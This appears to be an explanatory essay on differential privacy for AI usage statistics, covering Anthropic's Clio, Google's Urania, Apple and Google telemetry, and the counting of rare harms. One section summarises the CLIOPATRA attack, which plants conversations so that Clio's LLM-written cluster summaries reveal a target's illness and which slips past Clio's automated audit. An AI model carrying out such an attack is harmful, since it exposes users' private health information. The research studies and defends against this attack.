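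The counts would be easy to protect, though the clustering and the descriptions are harder. Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster, or roughly 30 in a cluster of 1,000. If each person could contribute at most ten conversations, Laplace noise at epsilon = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 14, so it would make the sizes of large clusters only slightly less accurate than they already are.

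### Opening the data to outside researchers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) announced the results of a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The participants were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found, for example, that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations.

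The researchers wrote the questions and received the cluster descriptions and counts, but never saw a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that staff also reviewed every cluster description before sharing it. They changed or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of clusters in each study, and said that from clusters about misuse they removed only descriptions of how users got around safeguards. Anthropic then published the data the researchers had received.

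Uncommon uses are hard to see in these data even without noise. The system drops clusters below the minimum size or merges them with others, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore warns against using cluster sizes to measure how common something is, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

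Exact counts can also reveal some of what the system withholds. In an example from the appendix, 70 of the 100 conversations in a cluster show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration. The system withholds the count for high frustration because it is too small, but anyone can find by subtraction that it is 1. Anthropic does not regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. If each published figure had independent noise added, subtraction would no longer reliably give the withheld count.

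### Can an attacker get private information out of Clio?

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat Clio's layers of protection. They ran their own copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and added artificial conversations in which people discussed their symptoms and illnesses. The attacker could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack extracted the target's illness from up to 65% of the artificial conversations and was almost always right when it produced an answer.

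The 65% figure comes from a version of Clio that ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, with a dataset of about 1,000 conversations. With Anthropic's own models, for which Clio's instructions were written, the figure was 17%. The attack also became less effective as the dataset grew. In a separate test with Anthropic's models, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted the illness from 26% of target conversations in a dataset of 1,000, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. The pilot's samples were larger still, so the success rate there would probably be lower.

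But a low average does not protect the few people whose illness the attack reveals. The last layer of protection, an automated audit, was also weak. The attack exposed an illness in 163 clusters across the four families of models, and the audit flagged none of them. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the live system or test whether human reviewers would have noticed the leaks.

Anthropic responded to the report by acknowledging the overall risk of such attacks, commenting on how feasible this one was, and describing defenses it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access to the system. In the appendix to the pilot, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know in advance what a study was about or which dates it covered. The planted conversations would also have to be included in a random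 sample of a very large number of conversations, end up in the same cluster, and pass automated and human review.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters Anthropic was about to publish, and could not identify anyone. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not consider this a breach of anyone's privacy, but plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies.

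Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, because the auditors worked only from finished output and the attack begins before the analysis. Researchers who take part in a study, or people they know, could learn its topic in advance, and publishing the clusters gives them a reason to attempt the attack. They add that malicious users reportedly already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude. In their view, an audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems most likely today.

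The two sides mostly address different questions. The audit is good evidence that the published clusters do not identify people, at least not easily. It provides little evidence about whether someone could tamper with a future study, and for that Anthropic relies on an estimate of how much effort tampering would take. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher who misuses the study's questions and, separately, outsiders who plant conversations. The reply concerns someone who does both.

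Other companies rely on similar protections. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users, while Microsoft groups and summarizes health conversations much as Clio does. They believe both systems, and one from Google, are vulnerable in principle, but they have not tested them. Kairouz works at Google and also helped develop two systems that use differential privacy, Urania and the one that analyzes voice recordings on Google's phones.

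### A version of Clio with a guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, show that a system like Clio can satisfy differential privacy if nothing in a summary comes directly from a conversation. Urania first makes a list of about 200 keywords, either from public data or privately from the conversations themselves. It then works in four steps:

1. It converts a short summary of each conversation into numbers and uses a private clustering method to find the centers of the clusters. Each conversation belongs to the nearest center.
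2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
3. In each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from the list for each of a sample of conversations. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
4. A language model writes a description of the cluster from these keywords alone.

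The model receives only the keywords, so the last step is post-processing, and the guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions or a later model behaves differently. In Clio, by contrast, the privacy of the output depends on how the models behave.

Every other step uses the conversations, so each uses up part of the privacy guarantee:

total epsilon = epsilon for the keyword list + epsilon for the centers + epsilon for the sizes + epsilon for the keyword counts

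A conversation belongs to only one cluster, so counting keywords in thousands of clusters costs no more than counting them in one. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on conversations from LMSYS-1M-Chat, another public dataset, and compared the results with a simplified version of Clio that they had built themselves. The table shows how they divided epsilon and what share of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's:

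| Total epsilon | Keyword list | Centers | Sizes | Keyword counts | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | – | – | 91% |
| 17 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 72% |
| 14 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 46% |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8% |

Even the strongest of these guarantees is fairly weak. At epsilon = 5, an observer who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain conversation is in the data could become 60% certain that it is, and more than nine in ten topics are missing. At epsilon = 17, the observer's odds can change by a factor of about 24 million, and more than a quarter of the topics are still missing. About 9 percentage points of the loss are not caused by noise and probably come from describing clusters with a limited set of keywords.

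### Where the topics go

The noise on the cluster sizes is too small to explain these losses. At epsilon = 1 it changes a size by only one or two, while the simplified Clio had about 150 conversations per cluster on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the private clustering. With less epsilon, it finds fewer usable centers, and some are so badly placed that no conversation belongs to them. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at a total epsilon of 17 to about 300 at a total of 5. If the same conversations were spread over 300 clusters, each would hold about 12 times as many on average. Small topics then become part of larger ones, much as the small cells of a table are combined in its marginal totals.

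Empty cells are a problem for the keyword counts because most of the 200 keywords have nothing to do with a given cluster, so their true counts are zero. One conversation can change five counts, so the noise has a scale of 5 divided by the epsilon for this step. With an epsilon of 1, the largest noise value among 200 empty cells is typically about 23. A relevant keyword must therefore appear in more than about 23 of the sampled conversations to rank reliably above all the irrelevant ones. With an epsilon of 5, about 5 conversations are enough.

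Urania loses some information because its keyword list is short. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation in a cluster called "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a specific word like "Russian" may not be on the keyword list. When Urania builds the list privately, it uses partition selection, which excludes words that few conversations contain.

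There are two reasons for caution about the exact percentages. At a setting close to the second row of noisy results in the table, changing only how the keyword list was made raised the share of topics from 45% to 59%. The measure also treats the simplified Clio's output as correct, although that system makes mistakes too. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared, so their results do not directly show that the rarest go first, though that would be natural.

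Other measures look much better. When a language model compared the two systems' descriptions of the same conversation, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This rate was about the same at epsilon = 5 as at epsilon = 17, even though most of the topics that remained at 17 were gone at 5, so the comparison was apparently insensitive to the loss. When the model rated the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Urania's descriptions were close in meaning to the nearest description from the simplified Clio, but a few general descriptions could achieve this while leaving out most topics.

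*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents Urania as a way for companies to learn about broad uses and improve their platforms. Urania can probably do that at the higher values of epsilon. Clio would work better for a company looking for a new or unusual use, as long as the company keeps the results internal.

### Does the noise stop attacks in practice?

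Liu and colleagues compared the privacy of the two systems using a simple attack designed to detect one sensitive conversation among 100. The attack scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania at epsilon = 21. Random guessing would score 0.5. With only 200 runs for each system, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The test by Annamalai and colleagues is more informative because their attack works well against Clio. They ran it against a version of Urania whose keyword list was the possible illnesses, which is close to the worst case. At epsilon = 25, 15% to 51% of the attack's answers were correct, depending on the language model, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. Noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At epsilon = 50, 58% to 100% of the answers were correct.

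An epsilon of 25 guarantees practically no privacy, so the protection at that level came from how this system responded to this attack, and a better attack might do more damage. At epsilon values low enough to rule that out, Urania has so far lost most of the topics.

### One conversation or one person?

Each epsilon value in Urania applies to a single conversation, and the values add up across a person's conversations. At epsilon = 5, someone who has one conversation a day for a month has a weaker guarantee of about epsilon = 150. The people who use AI systems most therefore have the weakest protection, and they have probably revealed the most about themselves.

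The difference also affects which clusters appear. Clio requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, so one person cannot fill a cluster alone. Urania's threshold counts conversations, so a person who discusses the same rare illness in 200 conversations could fill a cluster that easily passes it, and the description might then name the illness. Urania's guarantee allows this because it covers single conversations, and removing any one of the 200 would change very little. In this respect, Clio's rule protects people better, even though it offers no formal guarantee.

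A company could protect whole accounts by using only one randomly chosen conversation from each. If 100,000 people had ten conversations each, this would discard 900,000 of the million conversations, and a topic with 150 conversations would shrink to about 15. It could instead keep all ten and give each conversation a tenth of epsilon, which would multiply the Laplace noise by ten. Either approach would make uncommon topics even harder to find. Liu and colleagues describe protection for whole users as an important open problem.

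### Apple's popular prompts

Some companies already use differential privacy to answer simpler questions about AI features. Apple uses it to learn which prompts are popular in Genmoji, a feature that makes custom emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". It randomly polls devices whose users have agreed to share analytics, checking whether a certain prompt fragment has appeared on each device. A device sometimes sends the true answer and sometimes a random one, so Apple cannot rely on any single answer.

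Apple sets the share of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. It treats the loss of unique and rare prompts as a benefit, because it mainly wants to test its models on typical requests. Apple does not give the value of epsilon, so outsiders can't judge how strong the guarantee is.

A threshold of hundreds of people is much higher than the 14 or so that partition selection needs at epsilon = 1, because each device adds its own noise before Apple receives anything. Suppose each device randomizes a yes-or-no answer at epsilon = 1, as with the disease status in the genetic example. If a million devices respond, the estimated number of users has a standard deviation of about 960, compared with about 1.4 if a trusted server counted the true answers and added noise once. With 10,000 devices it is still about 96, so a term would need nearly 300 users to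 stand out clearly. The advantage is that users do not have to trust a server with their data.

For longer texts such as emails, Apple starts with artificial messages and sends numerical representations of them to participating devices. Each device compares these with a few of its user's recent emails and reports, with noise, which artificial message is closest. Apple uses the messages that devices report most often to test and improve its models. A subject has almost no chance of influencing the result if it appears in only a few people's emails or if Apple's artificial messages never covered it.

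### Google's voice recordings

Google avoids most of the extra noise by using secure hardware in place of a trusted operator. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google analyzes transcripts from Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has agreed to take part, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. Inside the secure hardware, a small language model assigns each transcript to a category, such as reminders or business meetings. The system then adds noise to the category counts and releases only the noisy counts. In the published example, epsilon is 1.

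As with Urania, the guarantee does not depend on the language model. An analyst can ask any question, even one designed to single out a user, because the noise limits what the answer can reveal. The analyst cannot see the transcripts, and outsiders can check the published code. However, the hardware has known weaknesses. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that it does not yet prevent leaks through indirect signals such as the timing of computations.

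*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives an example in which the system can release the categories "reminder" and "business meeting" but withholds the uncommon "alien encounter". The system handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. At epsilon = 1, a category with 5,000 of them would receive noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, or 0.03% of the category's count. If delta were one in a million and each upload counted toward one category, a category that the analyst had not listed in advance would need about 14 uploads, or 0.014% of the inputs, for an even chance of being found.

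These losses are far smaller than Urania's, mainly because Google's system has a simpler task. It counts short labels and doesn't have to discover or describe clusters. If the analyst lists the categories in advance, the system doesn't even have to determine which ones it may publish.

The system does have to limit how much each upload can contribute. An analyst who cannot see the data doesn't know where to set the limit, so the system estimates it privately from a random part of the uploads and uses the rest for the counts. No upload is in both parts, so epsilon stays at 1 instead of adding up as it does in Urania. The system aims to set the limit at the 83rd percentile, so about 17% of uploads exceed it and lose some of their contributions. If those uploads contain unusual categories, the published counts will be too low.

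Lagzdin and Ramage say that the guarantee covers each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload from a device as a separate unit. These guarantees are the same only if each person's data arrives in a single upload. Otherwise, the person's guarantee is weaker. Google plans to let analysts define the unit themselves, for example as all of one person's data from one week, and to combine the uploads before adding noise.

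## Can rare events in AI data be counted reliably under differential privacy?

Publishers can count a rare event reliably if it happens to enough people. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so accuracy depends on how many people the event happens to, whatever their share of all users. Counts become unreliable when the event happens to only a few people, or when a publisher divides a large count among many categories.

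### Common deaths and rare heart attacks

In *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, Shoham and Ligett add Laplace noise to the results of three medical studies. The first tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks. Only 1.3% of its 22,071 participants had a heart attack, 104 of them on aspirin and 189 on a placebo. The second compared smoking among people with and without breast cancer, with between 124 and 163 people in each of the four cells of its table. The third tested the antibiotic streptomycin on 107 people with tuberculosis. Four of the 55 patients who received it died, as did 14 of the 52 who did not.

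The table shows the average width of the 95% confidence interval. The relative risk is one group's rate divided by the other's, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's.

| Study and measure | Estimate | No noise | Epsilon = 2 | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, relative risk of a heart attack | 0.55 | 0.264 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Smoking, odds ratio | 1.41 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.979 | 1.126 |
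| Streptomycin, relative risk of survival | 1.27 | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.668 | 140.9 |
| Streptomycin, odds ratio | 4.70 | 14.0 | 44.2 | 1,101 | 61,736 |

The noise did far more damage to the streptomycin trial's results than to the aspirin trial's, even though deaths in the streptomycin trial were about 13 times as common as heart attacks in the aspirin trial. At epsilon = 1, it widened the aspirin interval by 3% but made the streptomycin odds ratio useless. That odds ratio depends on the four deaths among treated patients, and the noise can easily push such a small count close to zero. The relative risk of survival held up better because it depends on larger counts, 51 and 38 survivors.

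The published widths probably overstate how much the noise widens the intervals. They match the paper's own formulas only if the noise on each count is twice as large as the paper says, so the column for epsilon = 1 seems to show results for epsilon = 0.5. The average width of 140.9 is also misleading, because by the same formulas a typical interval in that case would be only about 1.1 wide. The average is so high because in about four of the 100,000 trials the noise cut the count of 38 survivors to the permitted minimum of 1, which gave an interval millions wide.

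Even without privacy noise, the width of the interval for the streptomycin odds ratio is three times the estimate. This fits Shoham and Ligett's argument that noise causes serious problems only where sampling error already does.

### A billion users

Suppose an AI company has a billion users, and 0.01% of them show a certain behavior during a year. That is 100,000 people, and at epsilon = 1 the noise on the total has a standard deviation of 1.4. The company could then break the figure down, with each person falling into a single cell:

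| Breakdown | Cells | Average count | Noise relative to the average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0014% |
| 200 countries | 200 | 500 | 0.28% |
| 200 countries, 50 topics | 10,000 | 10 | 14% |
| 200 countries, 50 topics, 52 weeks | 520,000 | 0.19 | 735% |

In the last row, the table is sparse again, with at least 420,000 empty cells, more than 10,000 of which would show a value above 3. The averages also hide differences between countries. A country with 10,000 users would have about one person with this behavior in the year, so even its annual total would be unreliable.

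The table applies if the company counts each person in only one week. If a person can appear in all 52 weeks, the sensitivity is 52 and the noise in every cell has a standard deviation of about 74. Genetic studies have the same problem because each person contributes to the counts for many SNPs.

Letting people appear more than once also raises the counts, but usually by much less than it raises the noise. If the average person showed the behavior in two weeks of the year, the average cell would hold 0.38 people. The noise would be about 190 times that count, because it must be large enough to hide someone who appears every week.

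Gaussian noise would reduce the standard deviation from 74 to about 30 if the company accepted a delta of one in a million. The company could also promise epsilon = 1 for each week separately and keep the standard deviation at 1.4. Someone who appeared every week would then have a guarantee of only epsilon = 52 for the year.

### How large does a count have to be?

Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity/ε. Dividing this by the count gives the relative error, r. The smallest count that achieves a chosen relative error is therefore

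√2 × sensitivity / (ε × r)

| Relative error | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 0.1 | Epsilon = 1, sensitivity 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 141 | 1,414 | 7,354 |
| 5% | 28 | 283 | 1,471 |
| 20% | 7 | 71 | 368 |

The formula does not include the number of users. The noise added to a count of 28 has a standard deviation of about 5% of the count, whether the count comes from a billion users or from a trial with 1,000. Laplace noise exceeds its standard deviation about a quarter of the time, so keeping the error below 5% in 95% of releases at epsilon = 1 requires a count of about 60.

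For this reason, NIST advised analysts, in the 2023 draft of its guidelines, to study large groups. It gave the example of one Massachusetts census district's population by race. At epsilon = 1, the margin of error for American Indians, the smallest group, was larger than the group itself, and the noise could have reduced its published count to zero. At this setting, 95% of the noise falls within 3 of zero, so the group must have had only a few members.

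When NIST released the final guidelines in 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said that small groups stand out more and that publishers may need more noise to protect them, according to NIST. Differential privacy already sets the noise to hide any single person, so a small group doesn't automatically require more. But a publisher worried about such groups may choose a smaller epsilon, which would reduce the accuracy of small counts the most.

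The formula also assumes that the publisher chose the categories before looking at the data. Otherwise the publisher must use partition selection, and a category needs about 14 people at epsilon = 1 to have an even chance of appearing.

### Signs of distress among chatbot users

Some published figures about AI use describe rare events with very large counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of three problems. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the shares had stayed the same, they would correspond to the following numbers:

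| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

OpenAI could publish these figures every week with a strong privacy guarantee. One person can show all three signs, so a year of weekly figures has a sensitivity of 3 × 52, or 156. With epsilon = 1 for the whole year, the noise in each figure would have a standard deviation of about 221 people, or 0.035% of the smallest figure. Rounding adds far more uncertainty, because "0.07%" could mean between 585,000 and 675,000 people.

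For a country with 20,000 weekly users, the same rate gives 14 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Noise of 221 would make a weekly series useless there. A single release of the three figures would have noise with a standard deviation of about 4, which might still be low enough to distinguish 14 people from none.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to examine how such conversations might undermine users' own judgment. It estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

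The first of these estimates implies about 1,140 conversations in the sample. Random sampling gives this count a standard deviation of about 34 conversations, or 3%. Noise that protects single conversations at epsilon = 1 would have a standard deviation of 1.4 conversations, or 0.12%. Sampling therefore reduced accuracy much more than differential privacy would have. NIST likewise found in its draft that Laplace noise with epsilon around 1 usually gives more accurate answers than using only part of the data.

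### What if the classifier is wrong?

Companies find these conversations with automatic classifiers, which make mistakes. In the billion-user example, suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of the 100,000 people who show the behavior and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90,000 people correctly and about a million by mistake. The count would be about 11 times the true number, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would make no visible difference.

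The company can subtract the expected false alarms if it knows the classifier's error rates, but it would need to know them very precisely. If it assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when the true rate was 0.11%, its corrected estimate would be about 211,000 people instead of 100,000. To measure the rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 100,000 users who don't show the behavior.

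OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases. It also warns that small changes in measurement can significantly affect its figures, and that later figures may not be comparable.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Clinicians rating whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a user is in crisis is a different task, but experts would probably disagree about some of those cases too.

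A publisher can state exactly how much noise it added, but the classifier's error rates are estimates and can vary by user group or language. For large counts like OpenAI's, outside researchers would learn more from a careful test of the classifier than from a larger epsilon.

### Why hiding one person also hides three

Suppose three accounts have used a model to plan a serious attack. Removing them from the data one at a time changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε each time. A result is therefore at most e^(3ε) times as likely with all three accounts in the data as with none.

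At epsilon = 0.1, this factor is 1.35, so readers can hardly tell three accounts from none. At epsilon = 1, it is about 20, which makes some detection possible. If the company publishes a noisy count for this one kind of misuse, a reader could treat any value above 3 as a warning. The warning would appear half the time if there were three accounts and 2.5% of the time if there were none. No other method with this guarantee can detect the accounts more often at the same false alarm rate, because the guarantee limits the detection rate to about 20 times that rate, or about 50%.

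That might be good enough for one suspected kind of misuse. A reader who monitored 1,000 kinds would get about 25 false alarms even if no misuse had occurred. With a delta of one in a million, a category that the company had not listed in advance and that contained three accounts would appear at most once in 90,000 releases.

For a group of one, the count and the noise are about the same size, which NIST describes as exactly what a publisher should want. The guarantee also covers attackers, but it may protect them less than it seems to if it applies only to single conversations, because three accounts with hundreds of conversations could then pass a threshold like Urania's.

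### A rare language in a training corpus

A developer might want to publish how many authors wrote in each language in its training data. It can take the list of the world's roughly 7,000 languages from a public source, so it doesn't need partition selection. If each author writes in one language, the noise at epsilon = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 authors, which is about 0.5% of the count for a language with 300 authors and 28% for a language with five.

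Readers would have more trouble telling which languages are in the corpus at all. If 6,000 languages had no authors, about 150 of them would still show a value above 3, so a language with five authors would be hard to distinguish from them. The same applies to any small minority that a developer counts in its data.

Misidentified documents could again distort the count more than the noise does. If the corpus contains a billion English documents and the software mistakes one in 100,000 of them for the rare language, it will add 10,000 English documents to that language's count. If only 100 documents are really in the rare language, almost all the documents counted would be English.

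Authors may also have little reason to hide which language they write in. A developer could ask a small community for permission to publish an exact figure, which would be more useful to the community than a noisy one.

### The first reports of a new harm

A new harm starts with a count of one, often in a category that nobody has defined yet. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, described a man in his 30s whose manic episode followed drug use. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They note that most earlier reports of this phenomenon came from the news media. Much of the insight came from excerpts of the man's conversations, which a differentially private table could not have contained.

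Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center looked for more cases in patient records from December 2022 to April 2026 (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*). They searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two people then read the notes and separated harmful chatbot use from harmless use, such as searching for recipes, and from delusions about AI in patients with no documented chatbot use. They sorted the harmful cases by the chatbot's role, such as triggering new symptoms or worsening existing ones.

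Each of these distinctions makes the groups smaller. People also had to read the notes to make them, because a keyword search cannot separate recipes from delusions. A noisy count of the keyword would have been accurate but a poor measure of the harm.

Public statistics with differential privacy can show how widespread a harm has become once researchers have defined it and the number of cases has grown, but they are a poor early warning system. If the count starts at one person and doubles every month, it takes almost four months to reach the 14 people that partition selection needs for an even chance of publishing the category at epsilon = 1.

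### Can a system treat rare events separately?

*AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a system that handles rare and common events in logs of language model use differently. It labels a category rare if its share of the data is below a threshold, such as 1%. The system randomizes common values much as Apple's devices do, and an aggregator estimates their true frequencies. It adds no noise to rare values. The aggregator collects them and is supposed to reveal only counts and mathematical bounds.

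Gaikwad argues that rare events have "effective zero-ε" protection because observers can't tell them apart. But a rare value sent from the device unchanged clearly depends on the person's data, which a true epsilon of 0 would rule out. If the aggregator publishes an exact count, an observer who knows everyone else's data can work out the last person's by subtraction.

The proof does not support the claim either. It limits the chance that a rare category's observed share will exceed the threshold, which is a different question from whether someone can learn a person's value. The limit is

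exp(−2n(α − μ)²)

where n is the number of people, α is the threshold and μ is the category's true share. Gaikwad's simulation has 1,000 people, a threshold of 0.01 and a true share of 0.0025, so the limit is about 0.89. Even if it did measure the chance of identifying an event, it would allow an attacker to succeed 89% of the time. Gaikwad reports that a different formula, which would give about 0.0006, fits the simulations better, but offers no proof of it.

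In another simulation, an attacker repeatedly queried the system to estimate the shares of the rare categories. The average error fell from 0.003 with one query to 0.001 with ten or more. The true shares were 0.0025, so an attacker who always guessed zero would have had an error of 0.0025. The lower error of 0.001 suggests that the attacker learned something about the shares, although Gaikwad takes it as a sign that the rare events stayed hidden.

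The threshold is also based on a behavior's share of the dataset, when it should be based on the number of people who show it. Among a billion users, a 1% threshold would classify any behavior shown by fewer than ten million people as rare. All three of OpenAI's categories would fall below it, although ordinary Laplace noise would leave their counts almost exact. In a dataset of 50 people, a behavior shown by one person would count as common because that person makes up 2% of the data.

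Gaikwad acknowledges several other limits. Most words in a language model's vocabulary are rare without being sensitive, and two separate facts, such as a name and an address, can together identify someone. The simulations used 20 categories, while a vocabulary can have more than 50,000. A publisher may have good reasons to treat rare events differently, but AlignDP does not show how to publish them accurately under differential privacy.

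### What can a publisher do with small counts?

The simplest remedy is to use broader categories. In the billion-user example, dropping the weeks and topics raises the average count from 0.19 to 500 and reduces the relative noise to 0.28%. But the national total then hides a sudden cluster in one topic. A publisher can limit this loss of detail by asking users of the data which distinctions they need and merging the rest.

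Longer reporting periods help if people can appear repeatedly. Replacing weekly figures with one annual figure that counts each person once puts more people in each cell and reduces the sensitivity from 52 to 1. But a harm that began in January would not show up until the year ended. Quarterly figures would be a reasonable compromise for many purposes, with a sensitivity of 4 and a noise standard deviation of about 5.7 people at epsilon = 1.

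Publishing margins of error doesn't weaken privacy, because the size of the noise doesn't depend on the data. A reader who sees "3, plus or minus 3" knows that the true count may be zero. As Shoham and Ligett point out, analysts can also use the noisy counts to estimate how much of the uncertainty in a ratio comes from the noise. Publishers should always include margins of error, although they don't make a small count more informative. Margins that leave out classifier errors can give readers false confidence.

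A publisher can give a larger epsilon to a few important counts. At epsilon = 5, a single count is exact after rounding about 92% of the time, so three accounts would usually appear as three. The people in that small group would have weaker privacy, since an observer's odds that one of them is in the data could rise by a factor of 148. The publisher would also have to choose these counts before seeing the results. According to NIST, Howarth says there is no simple way to balance privacy and usefulness, and organizations have to decide each time they apply differential privacy.

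For early cases of a new harm, giving vetted researchers controlled access is usually better than publishing a table. Researchers can read records, as at Vanderbilt, or design questions and receive only summaries, as in Anthropic's pilot. Privacy then depends on contracts, reviews and trust instead of a mathematical guarantee, and people can still be exposed if the researchers publish exact small counts. The company or hospital also gets to decide who may check its claims.

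To stop serious misuse by a handful of accounts, a company has to identify them. Differential privacy does not prevent this because it restricts only what the company publishes. The company can later include these accounts in a broad annual total. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell how much misuse there was or whether the company responded well.

Internal use also reduces privacy for users whose conversations staff read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages among millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.
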